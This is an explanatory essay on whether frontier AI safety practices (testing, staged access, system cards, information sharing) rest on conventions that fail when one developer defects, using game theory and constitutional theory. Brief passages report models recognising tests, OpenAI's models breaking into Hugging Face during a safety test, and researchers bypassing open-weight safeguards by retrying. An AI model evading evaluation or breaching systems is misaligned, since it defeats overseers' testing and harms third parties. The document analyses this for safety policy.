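# Do frontier AI safety practices depend on conventions that fail when someone breaks them?

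## What are frontier AI safety practices, and when is one of them a convention?

Frontier AI safety practices are the precautions that companies take before and around the release of their most capable AI models. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Most of the precautions began as habits that a few of these companies shared before any law required them. The companies later wrote several of the habits into public promises, and since 2025 legislators in some places have made parts of them compulsory. The rest still depends on each company choosing to continue.

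Pre-deployment testing means checking a model for dangerous abilities and behaviour before its release. Both the developer's staff and outsiders do this work. Much of it is red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to get harmful results from the model. A system card, which some companies call a model card, is the report that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing, risks and safeguards. Under staged access, a developer first gives a new model to a limited set of users and may widen access later. Information sharing means giving other developers or governments findings on threats, weaknesses and dangerous abilities.

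A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model abilities call for which protections. OpenAI's framework is typical. The version quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, commits OpenAI not to deploy a model that could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk.

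### From habits to written promises

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write passable English prose, but held back the full version for fear of misuse. It released progressively larger versions over the following months, and the complete model that November. The same year, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed the model card, a short standard report on what a machine-learning model is for and how well it performs. Neither obliged anyone else to do the same. By March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4 with a long system card and an account of testing by outside experts, these practices had roughly their present form.

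The first general written promise came in July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. In the White House's text, *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised internal and external red-teaming "for all major public releases of new models within scope", on subjects that included biological and cyber risks. They also promised to share information on dangerous capabilities and on attempts to get round safeguards, to protect unreleased model weights (a model's trained parameters), and to invite outsiders to report flaws. The sixth commitment was to report each model's capabilities, limitations and appropriate uses, as a system card does. According to SSTI, an American organisation that follows innovation policy, this applied to all significant new public releases. The remaining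 commitments concerned labelling AI-made content, researching societal risks, and using AI on large social problems.

The meaning of "within scope" in the White House voluntary commitments changed in 2023, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025). In July, the commitments covered only models more powerful overall than any yet released, so they did not apply to a model that only matched GPT-4. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to the signatory's own most advanced model. Apple signed in July 2024, bringing the total to sixteen companies. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor them. Wang and colleagues scored the signatories on public evidence that they had kept their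 commitments, and the average score was 53%.

Safety frameworks, by contrast, were written documents from the start. METR proposed them in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to publish such frameworks, to state what level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risk below that level. Four more companies joined later. METR counted twelve developers with published frameworks as of December 2025. Nine of the frameworks included conditions for halting deployment, eight included conditions for halting development, and all twelve included a procedure for changing the framework.

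The White House commitments turned testing, public reporting and information sharing from habits into written promises. The Seoul commitments extended to more companies a promise that a few, beginning with Anthropic, had already made. Neither text includes a general promise of staged access, the oldest of these habits.

### What makes a practice a convention

The modern analysis of convention comes from the American philosopher David Lewis. Drivers in the United States keep to the right because they expect the drivers coming towards them to do the same, and the left would have served as well. Lewis, in *Convention* (1969), described how such a pattern sustains itself: each act of conformity gives people more reason to expect conformity, and that expectation is their reason to conform. His fuller definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) reproduces, concerns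 a regularity R in the behaviour of a population that meets the same situation again and again. R is a convention if the following things are true and are common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, knows that everyone else knows them, and so on:

1. Everyone follows R.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to follow R.
3. People have roughly the same preferences about the possible combinations of actions.
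4. Provided that all but one at least follow R, everyone wants the last person to follow it too.
5. There is a rival regularity, incompatible with R, of which condition 4 would also have been true.

Some of what AI companies do fits Lewis's definition of a convention well. If every developer reports results on the same tests, each has a reason to use those tests, and another set might have worked equally well. Pre-deployment testing fits badly. A company that skips a month of testing while its rivals test gains a month on them, so testing is closer to the prisoner's dilemma, a standard model of the temptation to cheat. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, two players who cooperate get 2 each, but a player who defects while the other cooperates gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. By contrast, a driver who moves to the left when everyone else drives on the right gains nothing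 and crashes. The economist Robert Sugden argues that cooperation can still become a convention if the same players meet repeatedly and each cooperates only as long as the other does, though Lewis's definition would exclude it.

Other critics, including the philosopher Margaret Gilbert, object that Lewis leaves out the sense that people ought to follow a convention. People who break a convention are reproached, and Gilbert considers this part of what a convention is. Lewis answered that conventions tend to become norms anyway, since someone who breaks one acts against other people's wishes as well as their own. The critics' version is more useful for understanding AI companies, because reproach may be the only thing that offsets the gain from cutting corners.

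The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit includes approval and disapproval in his definition of an informal norm, which Chafetz and Pozen (2018) quote in *How Constitutional Norms Break Down*. He defines a norm as a regularity that most members of a society conform to. Most of them also expect others to approve if they conform or disapprove if they don't, and that expectation strengthens the habit. Members must also share an awareness of all this. Pettit requires only "most" members where Lewis required "everyone", so a norm can survive some breaches.

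The English jurist A. V. Dicey, in *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution*, first published in 1885, divided the rules of British government into laws, which courts enforce, and conventions, which they do not. One of his conventions was that ministers resign when they lose the confidence of the House of Commons. Dicey took conventions seriously, and he saw that breaking them had unequal results. A government that failed to summon Parliament for more than a year would soon be acting illegally, because the annual statute authorising the army would lapse. A minister who broke some other convention might only become unpopular. The line between law and convention is less clear than Dicey made it. Ahmed, Albert and Perry, in *Enforcing Constitutional Conventions*, argue from Canadian, Indian and British cases that courts have sometimes enforced conventions too.

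From these accounts, we can define a convention as an unwritten rule that a group follows and expects others to follow, though no court would enforce it. A norm-breaker is a company or person that openly or quietly breaks a convention others in the field follow.

### Expectation, promise and law

A safety practice can rest on shared expectation, a published promise or law, and often rests on more than one. These bases are easy to confuse because the outward behaviour is the same in each case.

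A convention can be written down without becoming law. Dicey pointed out that most parliamentary procedure was convention even though it appeared in printed rules. Unlike a mere expectation, a published promise gives critics a text to hold the company to. But it covers only the companies that made it, and they can usually rewrite it. Elon Musk's company xAI is not among the sixteen signatories of the White House commitments, so a complaint that xAI broke them would make no sense. A convention, if there is one, also applies to newcomers who never signed anything.

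Promises and conventions can also turn into each other. Lewis imagined four campers who agree to look for firewood in different directions. Years later they have forgotten the agreement, and one of them has been replaced by a man who never heard of it, yet each still searches in his own direction because he expects the others to search in theirs. AI companies have mostly done the reverse, turning habits into promises.

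The law can also require either kind of practice. American police fine people who drive on the left, but Lewis thought the fines made little difference, since nobody wants to meet oncoming traffic. His example suggests a way to tell why a company follows a practice, using two hypothetical cases. In the first, the legal penalty is gone but every rival keeps up the practice. In the second, the penalty remains but every rival has stopped. A company that would continue only in the first case is following a convention, and one that would continue only in the second is obeying the law. A company that would continue in both has reasons of its own. California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it, so part of what they had only promised to do is now a legal requirement.

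### Jennings's test and the system card

Thought experiments of this kind are hard to run on real companies. The British constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings offered a more practical test, which the Supreme Court of Canada adopted in 1981. Forsey, in *The Courts and The Conventions of The Constitution*, quotes its three questions: what are the precedents, did the people involved believe that a rule bound them, and is there a reason for the rule? Jennings added that a single precedent with a good reason may be enough to establish a convention, but that many precedents do not establish one unless the people involved felt obliged to follow them.

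Forsey's example of a convention that started quickly comes from the British general election of 1868. Until then, a government that lost an election stayed in office until the new House of Commons voted it out. Disraeli, facing a clear Liberal majority, saw no point in waiting and resigned at once. Gladstone did the same in 1874, and a new practice had begun. A practice can also be regular without being a rule. In *The Role of Norms in Our Constitutional Order*, Whittington gives the example of recent American presidents nominating only people with judicial experience to the Supreme Court. A president who chose someone else might look unwise, but few people would call the choice an abuse of the public's trust. Whittington identifies a norm by asking whether those who follow the practice think it ought to constrain them, and whether a breach earns blame.

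AI developers have often, but not always, published a system card on the day they released a model. OpenAI did so with GPT-4 in March 2023, and Anthropic with Claude 3 in March 2024 and Claude 4 in May 2025. But OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and didn't publish its system card until August, and Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 about three weeks before it published a model card. These cases are stronger evidence for a rule that major models get a card than for a rule that the card comes out on release day.

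The companies' explanations for exceptions suggest that they felt an obligation to publish system cards. When OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one in April 2025, it said that the model was not a frontier model. Google described its early release of Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental. People seldom argue that they are exempt from a rule they don't recognise. This evidence is weakened, however, by the fact that both companies had signed the White House commitments and may have had that promise in mind. The reaction to xAI is stronger evidence. In July 2025, researchers at rival companies publicly criticised it for releasing Grok 4 without a system card. xAI had not signed those commitments, so the criticism could not rest on that promise alone. The critics expected a newcomer to do what the others did, which is close to what Pettit's definition requires.

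The rule exists because users, outside researchers and governments need to know a model's risks when it becomes available. A report published three months later does little to help them during those months. The argument is weaker for small updates, and companies can disagree in good faith about which updates are small.

On this evidence, by 2025 there was a convention that a frontier developer publishes a system card for a major new model. Same-day publication was a less settled part of the convention, and the meaning of "major" was open to dispute. The White House promise covered the card but, in SSTI's wording, set no date, so the timing depended only on expectation. Since 2026, California has required developers to publish a report on a new frontier model no later than its deployment.

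### The claim and its rivals

The claim is that frontier AI safety practices depend on conventions of this kind, which fail when a norm-breaker ignores them. Chafetz and Pozen call this destruction, in which someone openly flouts a norm and it ceases to exist, at least for a while. They describe two other ways a norm can end, and each is a rival explanation of what happens to norms in AI. In decomposition, people gradually reinterpret the norm, weakening it while presenting each step as compliance. The established developers could do this without any newcomer. In displacement by law, a binding rule replaces the norm, often after a breach or the fear of one, so a norm-breaker may leave the practice stronger. Chafetz and Pozen treat destruction and decomposition as ends of a continuum, and most real cases fall between them.

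Supporting the claim requires evidence that developers kept a practice, one of them dropped it, and the others then weakened theirs because of the breach. The order of events is not enough, since companies under commercial pressure might have cut back anyway. Their stated reasons help, but a rival's bad conduct is a convenient excuse. It would count against the claim if most developers kept the practice after a conspicuous breach, if the weakening had begun before the breach, or if the breach led to a binding and enforced rule.

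The claim's first step could also be wrong, because some practices may never have depended on what rivals do. In the White House text, the companies described robust red-teaming as "essential for building successful products". If they meant it, they have a reason to test their models even if their rivals don't.

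## Which practices need other developers to hold back as well?

A company may have good reasons to test its models whatever its rivals do. Those reasons make it more likely to continue alone, but they don't determine how much its testing would then achieve. If five frontier developers take a precaution and a sixth does not, the public keeps most of the benefit or hardly any of it, depending on the precaution.

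### Sums and weakest links

The economist Jack Hirshleifer worked out this difference in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983), a paper about public goods, which people enjoy whether or not they helped to provide them. Economists had usually assumed that contributions to a public good add up. Hirshleifer imagined a low island where each citizen builds a sea wall along his own stretch of coast. The sea comes in over the lowest wall and floods the whole island, so if one citizen builds nothing, his neighbours' walls are useless.

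If x₁ to xₙ are the individual contributions, the total protection X depends on the kind of good:

- Sum: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ
- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)

Hirshleifer's example of a best-shot good was a set of batteries firing at one incoming missile, where a single hit is enough. If six people contribute 10 units each and one of them stops, a good that depends on the total falls from 60 to 50, a weakest-link good (set by the smallest contribution) falls from 10 to 0, and a best-shot good (set by the largest) stays at 10.

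Hirshleifer also expected less free-riding with weakest-link goods, because a citizen of the island who builds a low wall floods his own house too. When contributions add up instead, each person can leave the work to the others and still enjoy most of the result. But on the island nobody gains by building higher than the lowest wall, so if one citizen refuses to build, the others have no reason to build either.

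AI developers differ from the islanders in two ways. First, only companies that can build a model with the dangerous ability need to guard against it. Second, a company that releases such a model early may earn money from it while most of the harm falls on other people, so it has less to fear from its own weak safeguards than an islander has from a low wall.

### Pre-deployment testing

Companies start by testing their own models. METR compared twelve safety frameworks in December 2025 and found that nine set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a model needs stronger protection. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with only a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. To see how close Claude 3.7 Sonnet came to this threshold,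 Anthropic ran trials to measure how much it helped novices, tested whether it could automate the work of acquiring a pathogen, and gave it a public set of biology questions. A weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, so seven of the twelve frameworks include an intention to draw out a model's full abilities.

Some developers then give outsiders access before release. The main government testers are the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). METR, an independent organisation, does similar work. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, illustrates what such tests involve. AISI gives each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which range from ones suited to a data analyst with little security knowledge to ones suited to an expert with at least ten years' experience.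 In a longer test, The Last Ones, a model has to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

The results go back to the developer, which decides whether to release the model, delay or restrict its release, or cancel it. Except where some recent laws impose duties, outside testers take part by invitation and cannot veto the decision. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards before release, and also during development for any model that reaches "Critical", its highest level of danger.

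In July 2026 several testers complained in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that their access was shrinking. Some had only days to study a model when they used to have weeks. They often shared a single connection with a cap on requests, so they could not run large tests before the release. Testing was also getting more expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, was asked for a harder version of a hacking test, built on serious unpublished software flaws, which can cost $50,000 to $100,000 each. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, said testing periods were short and access was limited because companies let testers in voluntarily, so testers "have to stay on their good side". He added that models had begun to recognise when they were being tested, which makes the results harder to trust.

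If one developer skips this testing, the others still learn as much about their own models from their tests as before, so only the benefit of that developer's own testing is lost. That loss is larger for the worst dangers. An untested model that gives bad medical advice mostly harms its own users, but one that could guide a novice through making a pathogen threatens everybody. An attacker can choose whichever model has the weakest safeguards, so careful work at five companies does not make up for carelessness at a sixth whose model is just as capable.

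Outsiders can make up part of the loss by testing a model after its release. This is easiest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download. AISI and CAISI both tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu AI) released in June 2026. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 probably had the strongest hacking abilities of any open-weight model at its release, though it was well behind the best closed American models. The safety organisation SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in its evaluation, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Such findings can warn users and governments, but Z.ai cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

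A rival can still weaken a developer's testing by making the developer hurry. The testers' complaints are consistent with this, since Axios described American companies racing to release new models. But none of the testers blamed a particular rival, and Chan's explanation, that testers depend on the companies' goodwill, would hold even if only one company were building frontier models.

Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, thinks that testing just before release comes too late, because a model with harmful aims could do damage during training or internal tests. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety test. Preventing a repeat depends on how well OpenAI contains its own tests, regardless of whether its rivals hold back.

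### Staged access

Staged access limits who can use an ability while defenders prepare for it, so it fails if anyone else makes the ability widely available. This happened to OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 in 2019. In February, OpenAI released a version with less than a tenth of the full model's parameters, but it had described its method well enough for others to copy.

Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, announced in June that he had built his own version of GPT-2 and would release it. After talking to OpenAI and others, he withheld it because he decided that the precedent mattered more than this one model. In August Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two recent graduates of Brown University, released their own version, built with about $50,000 worth of cloud computing. They reasoned that others could easily do the same. After that, anyone could get a full-sized model even though Leahy and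 OpenAI were still withholding theirs. Whether the delay prevented any harm is less clear. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse, which may mean that caution had worked or that GPT-2 was never very dangerous.

The ability at stake in 2026 was more clearly dangerous. On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from commercial release, offering it instead to selected defenders through a programme called Project Glasswing (Chmura, 2026, *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*). Anthropic researchers Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) write in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated exploits, programs that take advantage of security flaws, from start to finish without human help. They report that the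 defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable model.

The length of such a head start follows the weakest-link formula, with release dates in place of sea-wall heights. Suppose Anthropic announces an ability and restricts access to it on day t₀, and other developers make a comparable ability available without effective limits on days t₁, …, tₙ. The head start is then min(t₁, …, tₙ) − t₀. The earliest of those releases ends it, so the public gets no extra time if the other developers wait another year.

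In this case the developer was Z.ai, which presented GLM-5.3 on 14 August, a little over four months after Anthropic's announcement. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai briefly staged access too, giving selected security partners controlled access and delaying the public release of the weights by two weeks while it strengthened the safeguards. It acknowledged that after the release it could not control how people changed or used the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, set no end date for their limits. Both require organisations to register before they can use the models most capable of exploiting security flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

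Z.ai's safeguards did little to preserve the head start. In simulated attacks, Fasano and colleagues bypassed them 64% to 100% of the time, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models with safeguards. These researchers work for a competitor with an interest in showing that restricted release is safer, but AISI had a similar experience with earlier open-weight models. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model, occasionally refused a hacking task, and AISI got past the refusals by retrying a few times.

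When one developer holds back a model, a competitor undermines that restraint less by releasing an equally capable closed model than by releasing an open-weight one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also appeared in April 2026, and AISI counted it with Mythos Preview among the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. But the developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users, improve the safeguards and withdraw the model, options that a developer permanently gives up by releasing the weights.

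Baptista and Chen reported that Z.ai presented its release of GLM-5.3's weights as a challenge to the restricted access that Mythos represented. Z.ai wanted small security teams and open-source developers to have advanced defensive tools, rather than leaving those tools to a few companies. Hugging Face had already used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's models, because guardrails stopped American frontier models from helping. Restriction does hinder some defenders, but open release doesn't give small defenders a head start, since attackers can download the model on the same day.

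Some of the benefit outlasts the head start, because users who have installed the fix for a flaw are safe from it whatever other developers release. But they have to install it before attackers can exploit the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026 the research group showed GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working exploits. It did so for six Firefox releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The 10,000 vulnerabilities that Anthropic's partners found remain dangerous until software makers have fixed them and users have installed the fixes.

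### How long does the head start last?

Open-weight models lag behind closed ones, and the length of that lag gives a developer a rough idea of how long it can keep an ability scarce by holding back. Estimates from late 2026 range from about three to seven months.

The lowest figure comes from Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, who used a general index of AI ability from the company Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the leading open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337. Raschka found that the first publicly available closed model to reach that score, Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier.

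Epoch AI measured hacking ability alone. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was the best open-weight model and was six to seven months behind closed models. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 160, compared with 157 for GPT-5.4 from March, 162 for GPT-5.5 from April and 165 for Mythos Preview. By this measure, Z.ai had nearly matched Mythos Preview, but the best closed models had since reached 171.

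The two estimates differ partly because they cover different subjects. Epoch AI found that open-weight models had trailed closed ones by an average of four months on its general index since January 2026, which is much closer to Raschka's figure. A general index covers many abilities, and closed models had made an unusually large advance in hacking that spring. The estimates also cover different models, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, after Epoch AI had published its figure.

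Another part of the gap depends on the date to which the lag is measured. The lag grows every day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind a month later, though neither it nor Claude Fable 5.1 had changed. Epoch AI counted up to October, several weeks after Z.ai had released GLM-5.3. Counting only up to that release, as Raschka does for his figures at launch, would give a lag of between four and five months on Epoch AI's scores. The shorter figure is more useful to a company deciding whether to restrict a hacking ability, because the head start ends when somebody releases the weights.

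AISI's results from July are similar. GLM-5.2 matched closed models from four months earlier on the short hacking tasks and from almost seven months earlier on the simulated networks, though AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks. AISI had earlier measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. So closed models' head start in hacking seems to have shortened, at least up to the summer of 2026.

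These figures describe past delays, and a developer cannot count on the same delay next time. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores rest on only a few tests. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same level earlier with private models, in which case the lag behind the most advanced models is longer than it looks. The estimates also leave out price. A full run on AISI's simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, so attackers who wait for the open-weight model also pay less.

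Raschka's figures also show how much the lag can depend on a few companies. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind on 3 December. If only American companies had released weights, the lag on his measure would have been nearly twice as long.

### Information sharing

Companies share safety information with each other mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 the Forum announced a voluntary arrangement for its members to share information. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, found very few public details of how the arrangement works, so outsiders cannot tell how much the members share.

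Companies can also deal with each other directly. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic reported that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than Claude models to help with simulated misuse, a problem that a company's own testers might miss or play down. Felstead considers it a shortcoming that each company tested only models the other had already released. The findings could improve later models, but they came too late to affect the decisions to release these.

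In December 2026 the same two companies had to decide whom to tell about weaknesses they had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments secure. They had told the US government, and in a joint statement on 5 December they said that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. Warning the government was useful even if no other developer did the same, but the secrecy can last only until another company's model or a human mathematician finds the same weaknesses and publishes them. Withholding a discovery therefore depends on other developers holding back too, as staged access does.

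An ordinary warning is closer to Hirshleifer's best shot. If OpenAI discovers a trick that defeats most models' safeguards and tells the Forum, the other five members can act on it even though they didn't discover it themselves. Warnings about different problems add up. If each of the six members tells the other five what it knows, there are 30 lines of communication, and 20 remain if one member leaves. The company that leaves loses the most, because it hears from nobody while each remaining member still hears from four others. This gives the members a reason to stay.

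A developer outside the Forum doesn't receive its warnings and has no duty to send any. Members lose the most when the outsider knows something they don't, for instance because criminals prefer its models. But an outsider can still warn people by other routes. Axios reports that Z.ai, which is not a member, opened a public site for security flaws in August 2026. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity.

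Even companies that want to share have to consider American antitrust law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts usually condemn some agreements between competitors outright, such as those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits for competition against its harms. Felstead expects joint red-teaming and the exchange of incident reports would probably survive that test. Telling a rival about release dates or pricing plans would be riskier, because it could help the companies coordinate their business.

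Felstead worries more that companies will avoid even lawful cooperation because they are unsure where the legal limits are. In December 2024 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors. New guidelines would only partly help, because private plaintiffs can also bring antitrust cases. Anthropic asked the government in 2024 to explain what safety work companies could do together. A 2015 cybersecurity law let companies exchange information about threats without breaking antitrust law, and Felstead supports a similar exemption for information about the risks of frontier models.

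The legal risk is greatest for staged access, which is also the practice that most needs other developers to cooperate. A company that holds back a model on its own judgement faces little risk because it has made no agreement. If several companies agree to delay their releases or limit their models' abilities, a court could treat this as a restriction of output and condemn it without weighing the benefits. Felstead allows that a court might instead weigh them, under the rule of reason, because the arrangement is unfamiliar. Companies that held back because a law required it would be safe. Without such a law, a contract is risky, so each company has to act alone and hope that the others will too, which leaves staged access dependent on convention.

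### What companies had disclosed by the end of 2024

The study of the White House commitments by Wang and colleagues is the broadest early record of whether companies kept to these practices. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company did external red-teaming and whether it shared information with governments, and applied them to 16 companies using evidence up to the end of 2024. Scores averaged 53% and ranged from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

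The scores are weak evidence that membership helped. The members included most of the best-known developers, and companies that signed the commitments early also tended to score higher. Some indicators measured participation in a forum for sharing information, which gave members an advantage. Membership may still have helped, since companies that deal with each other regularly have more to lose by neglecting a shared practice.

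The lowest average score, 17%, was for the security of model weights, and eleven companies scored zero. Weak security at one developer can undo staged access, since a thief who copies a restricted model and publishes its weights ends the restriction for everyone. Yet a low score does not prove that a company broke its promise. Wang and colleagues gave a point only when a public document from the company itself showed that it had met the indicator, and only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish such evidence. A company may reasonably keep its security measures secret to avoid helping thieves. Some signatories also mostly did not develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

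### The practices ranked

The following table ranks the three practices by how much each depends on other developers, starting with the most dependent.

| Practice | What one developer can achieve alone | What is lost if another developer does not take part | Closest type of good | Dependence on others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | A head start for defenders, and lasting repairs to the flaws they fix in time | The rest of the head start, once the other developer releases a comparable ability without effective limits | Weakest link | High |
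| Information sharing | Warnings to governments, software makers and any company that will listen | The other developer's findings, and its chance to act on everyone else's | Best shot for a single warning, sum for many | Medium |
| Pre-deployment testing | Knowledge of its own model's dangers in time to add safeguards or delay release | Early knowledge of the other developer's model | Sum, except for disasters that a single model could make possible | Low |

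## When does one norm-breaker bring a convention down?

A developer that ignores staged access can end its rivals' head start with a single release, but the convention survives if the others still hold back their next models. Game theorists and sociologists have built simple mathematical models of decisions like whether to keep holding back. Models of repeated games, cascades and races are all relevant to AI companies. The harm done by one norm-breaker varies between them, mainly because they use different assumptions about how the other players respond.

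### Restraint in a repeated game

Suppose two frontier developers repeatedly release new models and decide each time whether to follow a shared practice. In each round, a company earns R if both follow it, T if only the other company does, and P if neither does. T is larger than R, so each company is tempted to break the practice, but R is larger than P, so both would rather follow it together than have neither follow it.

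Each company also values future earnings less than present ones. If its discount factor d is 0.8, earning 10 in the next round is worth 8 to it now. A company that is short of money, or doubts that it will still be competing in a few years, has a low d.

Suppose that both companies follow the practice until someone breaks it and then disregard it for ever, a strategy that game theorists call a grim trigger. A company that always complies earns R + dR + d²R + …, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A company that cheats earns T once and P in every later round, or T + dP/(1 − d) in all. Complying pays at least as well if

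d ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.50. These numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured such payoffs for AI companies.

Suppose a third company enters and never complies. It takes customers from the other two and brings back some of the danger the practice had prevented, so restraint is worth less to them. If R falls to 2 and T to 4 while P stays at 1, the threshold rises to 2/3, or about 0.67. It rises because a company that cheats still gains 2 in the first round but now loses only 1 in each later round, instead of 2. Two companies with a d of 0.8 will still keep the practice, but two with a d of 0.6, which would have kept it before the third company entered, will now drop it.

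If a second entrant lowers both R and T by another 1, then R equals P and the threshold reaches 1. No company values the future as much as the present, so none has a reason to hold back. For a weakest-link practice such as staged access, a single open release could lower R to P.

The result also depends on whose breach the two companies respond to. If each abandons the practice when anyone breaks it, the entrant ends the convention immediately, however patient the two are. If each responds only to the other's breach, the convention can continue between them. The payoffs alone don't determine which rule the companies will adopt.

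Slow detection also makes restraint harder. If the other company takes k rounds to notice the breach, the cheating company earns T in each of those rounds, and the condition becomes dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). With the original payoffs, a two-round delay raises the required d from 0.50 to 0.71, and a three-round delay raises it to 0.79. With one non-complying entrant and a two-round delay, the required d is 0.82.

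### Thresholds and cascades

The two complying companies in the repeated game are identical. The sociologist Mark Granovetter studied how groups behave when their members differ. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), he defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group they would have to see join before the benefits of joining, as they see them, begin to exceed the costs. An instigator has a threshold of zero, while a cautious citizen might wait until 80% or 90% of the crowd had joined. Granovetter suggested applying the same idea to striking, voting, adopting new inventions and leaving a boring lecture.

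Granovetter's main example has 100 people in a square, but ten AI developers are enough to show how the cascade works. Suppose the first will drop a practice whatever the others do, the second will drop it after one other has, the third after two, and so on up to the tenth, which waits for nine. The first company's breach leads the second to drop the practice, those two breaches lead the third to drop it, and the process continues until all ten have.

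If the second company's threshold is 2 instead of 1, the first company still breaks the practice, but no company is willing to go second, so the other nine keep it. This change raises the average threshold only from 4.5 to 4.6.

In general, if r(t) is the share of the group that has joined by time t, and F(x) is the share whose threshold is x or lower, then r(t + 1) = F(r(t)). The process stops when F(r) = r. In the second group it stops at one company in ten, because only one company has a threshold of 10% or lower.

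The same arithmetic applies to a newcomer. Suppose nine established developers have thresholds from 1 to 9, and all keep a practice that nobody has broken yet. If a norm-breaker enters, all nine eventually follow it. If the developer with a threshold of 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, all nine would keep the practice. But if a second norm-breaker then arrived, the two developers with thresholds of 2 would join in, and the rest would follow in turn. A convention's survival after one breach is therefore weak evidence that it would survive another.

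Granovetter warned against inferring people's attitudes from what a group does. He imagined newspapers describing the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although the two crowds were almost identical. It would be equally misleading to infer from a practice's collapse that AI companies never cared about it, or from its survival that they cared deeply. The norm-breaker behaves the same way in both examples, and one other company's threshold determines the outcome.

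Outsiders can rarely observe a company's threshold in advance. A company does publish something like its threshold when it makes a competitor-contingent commitment, which is a promise that binds only if rivals behave in a stated way. Some companies may have their own reasons to keep following a practice whatever others do. In Granovetter's terms, they have a threshold of 100%, and a few of them can leave a gap between thresholds that stops a cascade halfway.

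### A race with no rule to break

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute modelled a competition to build the first very powerful AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI then succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

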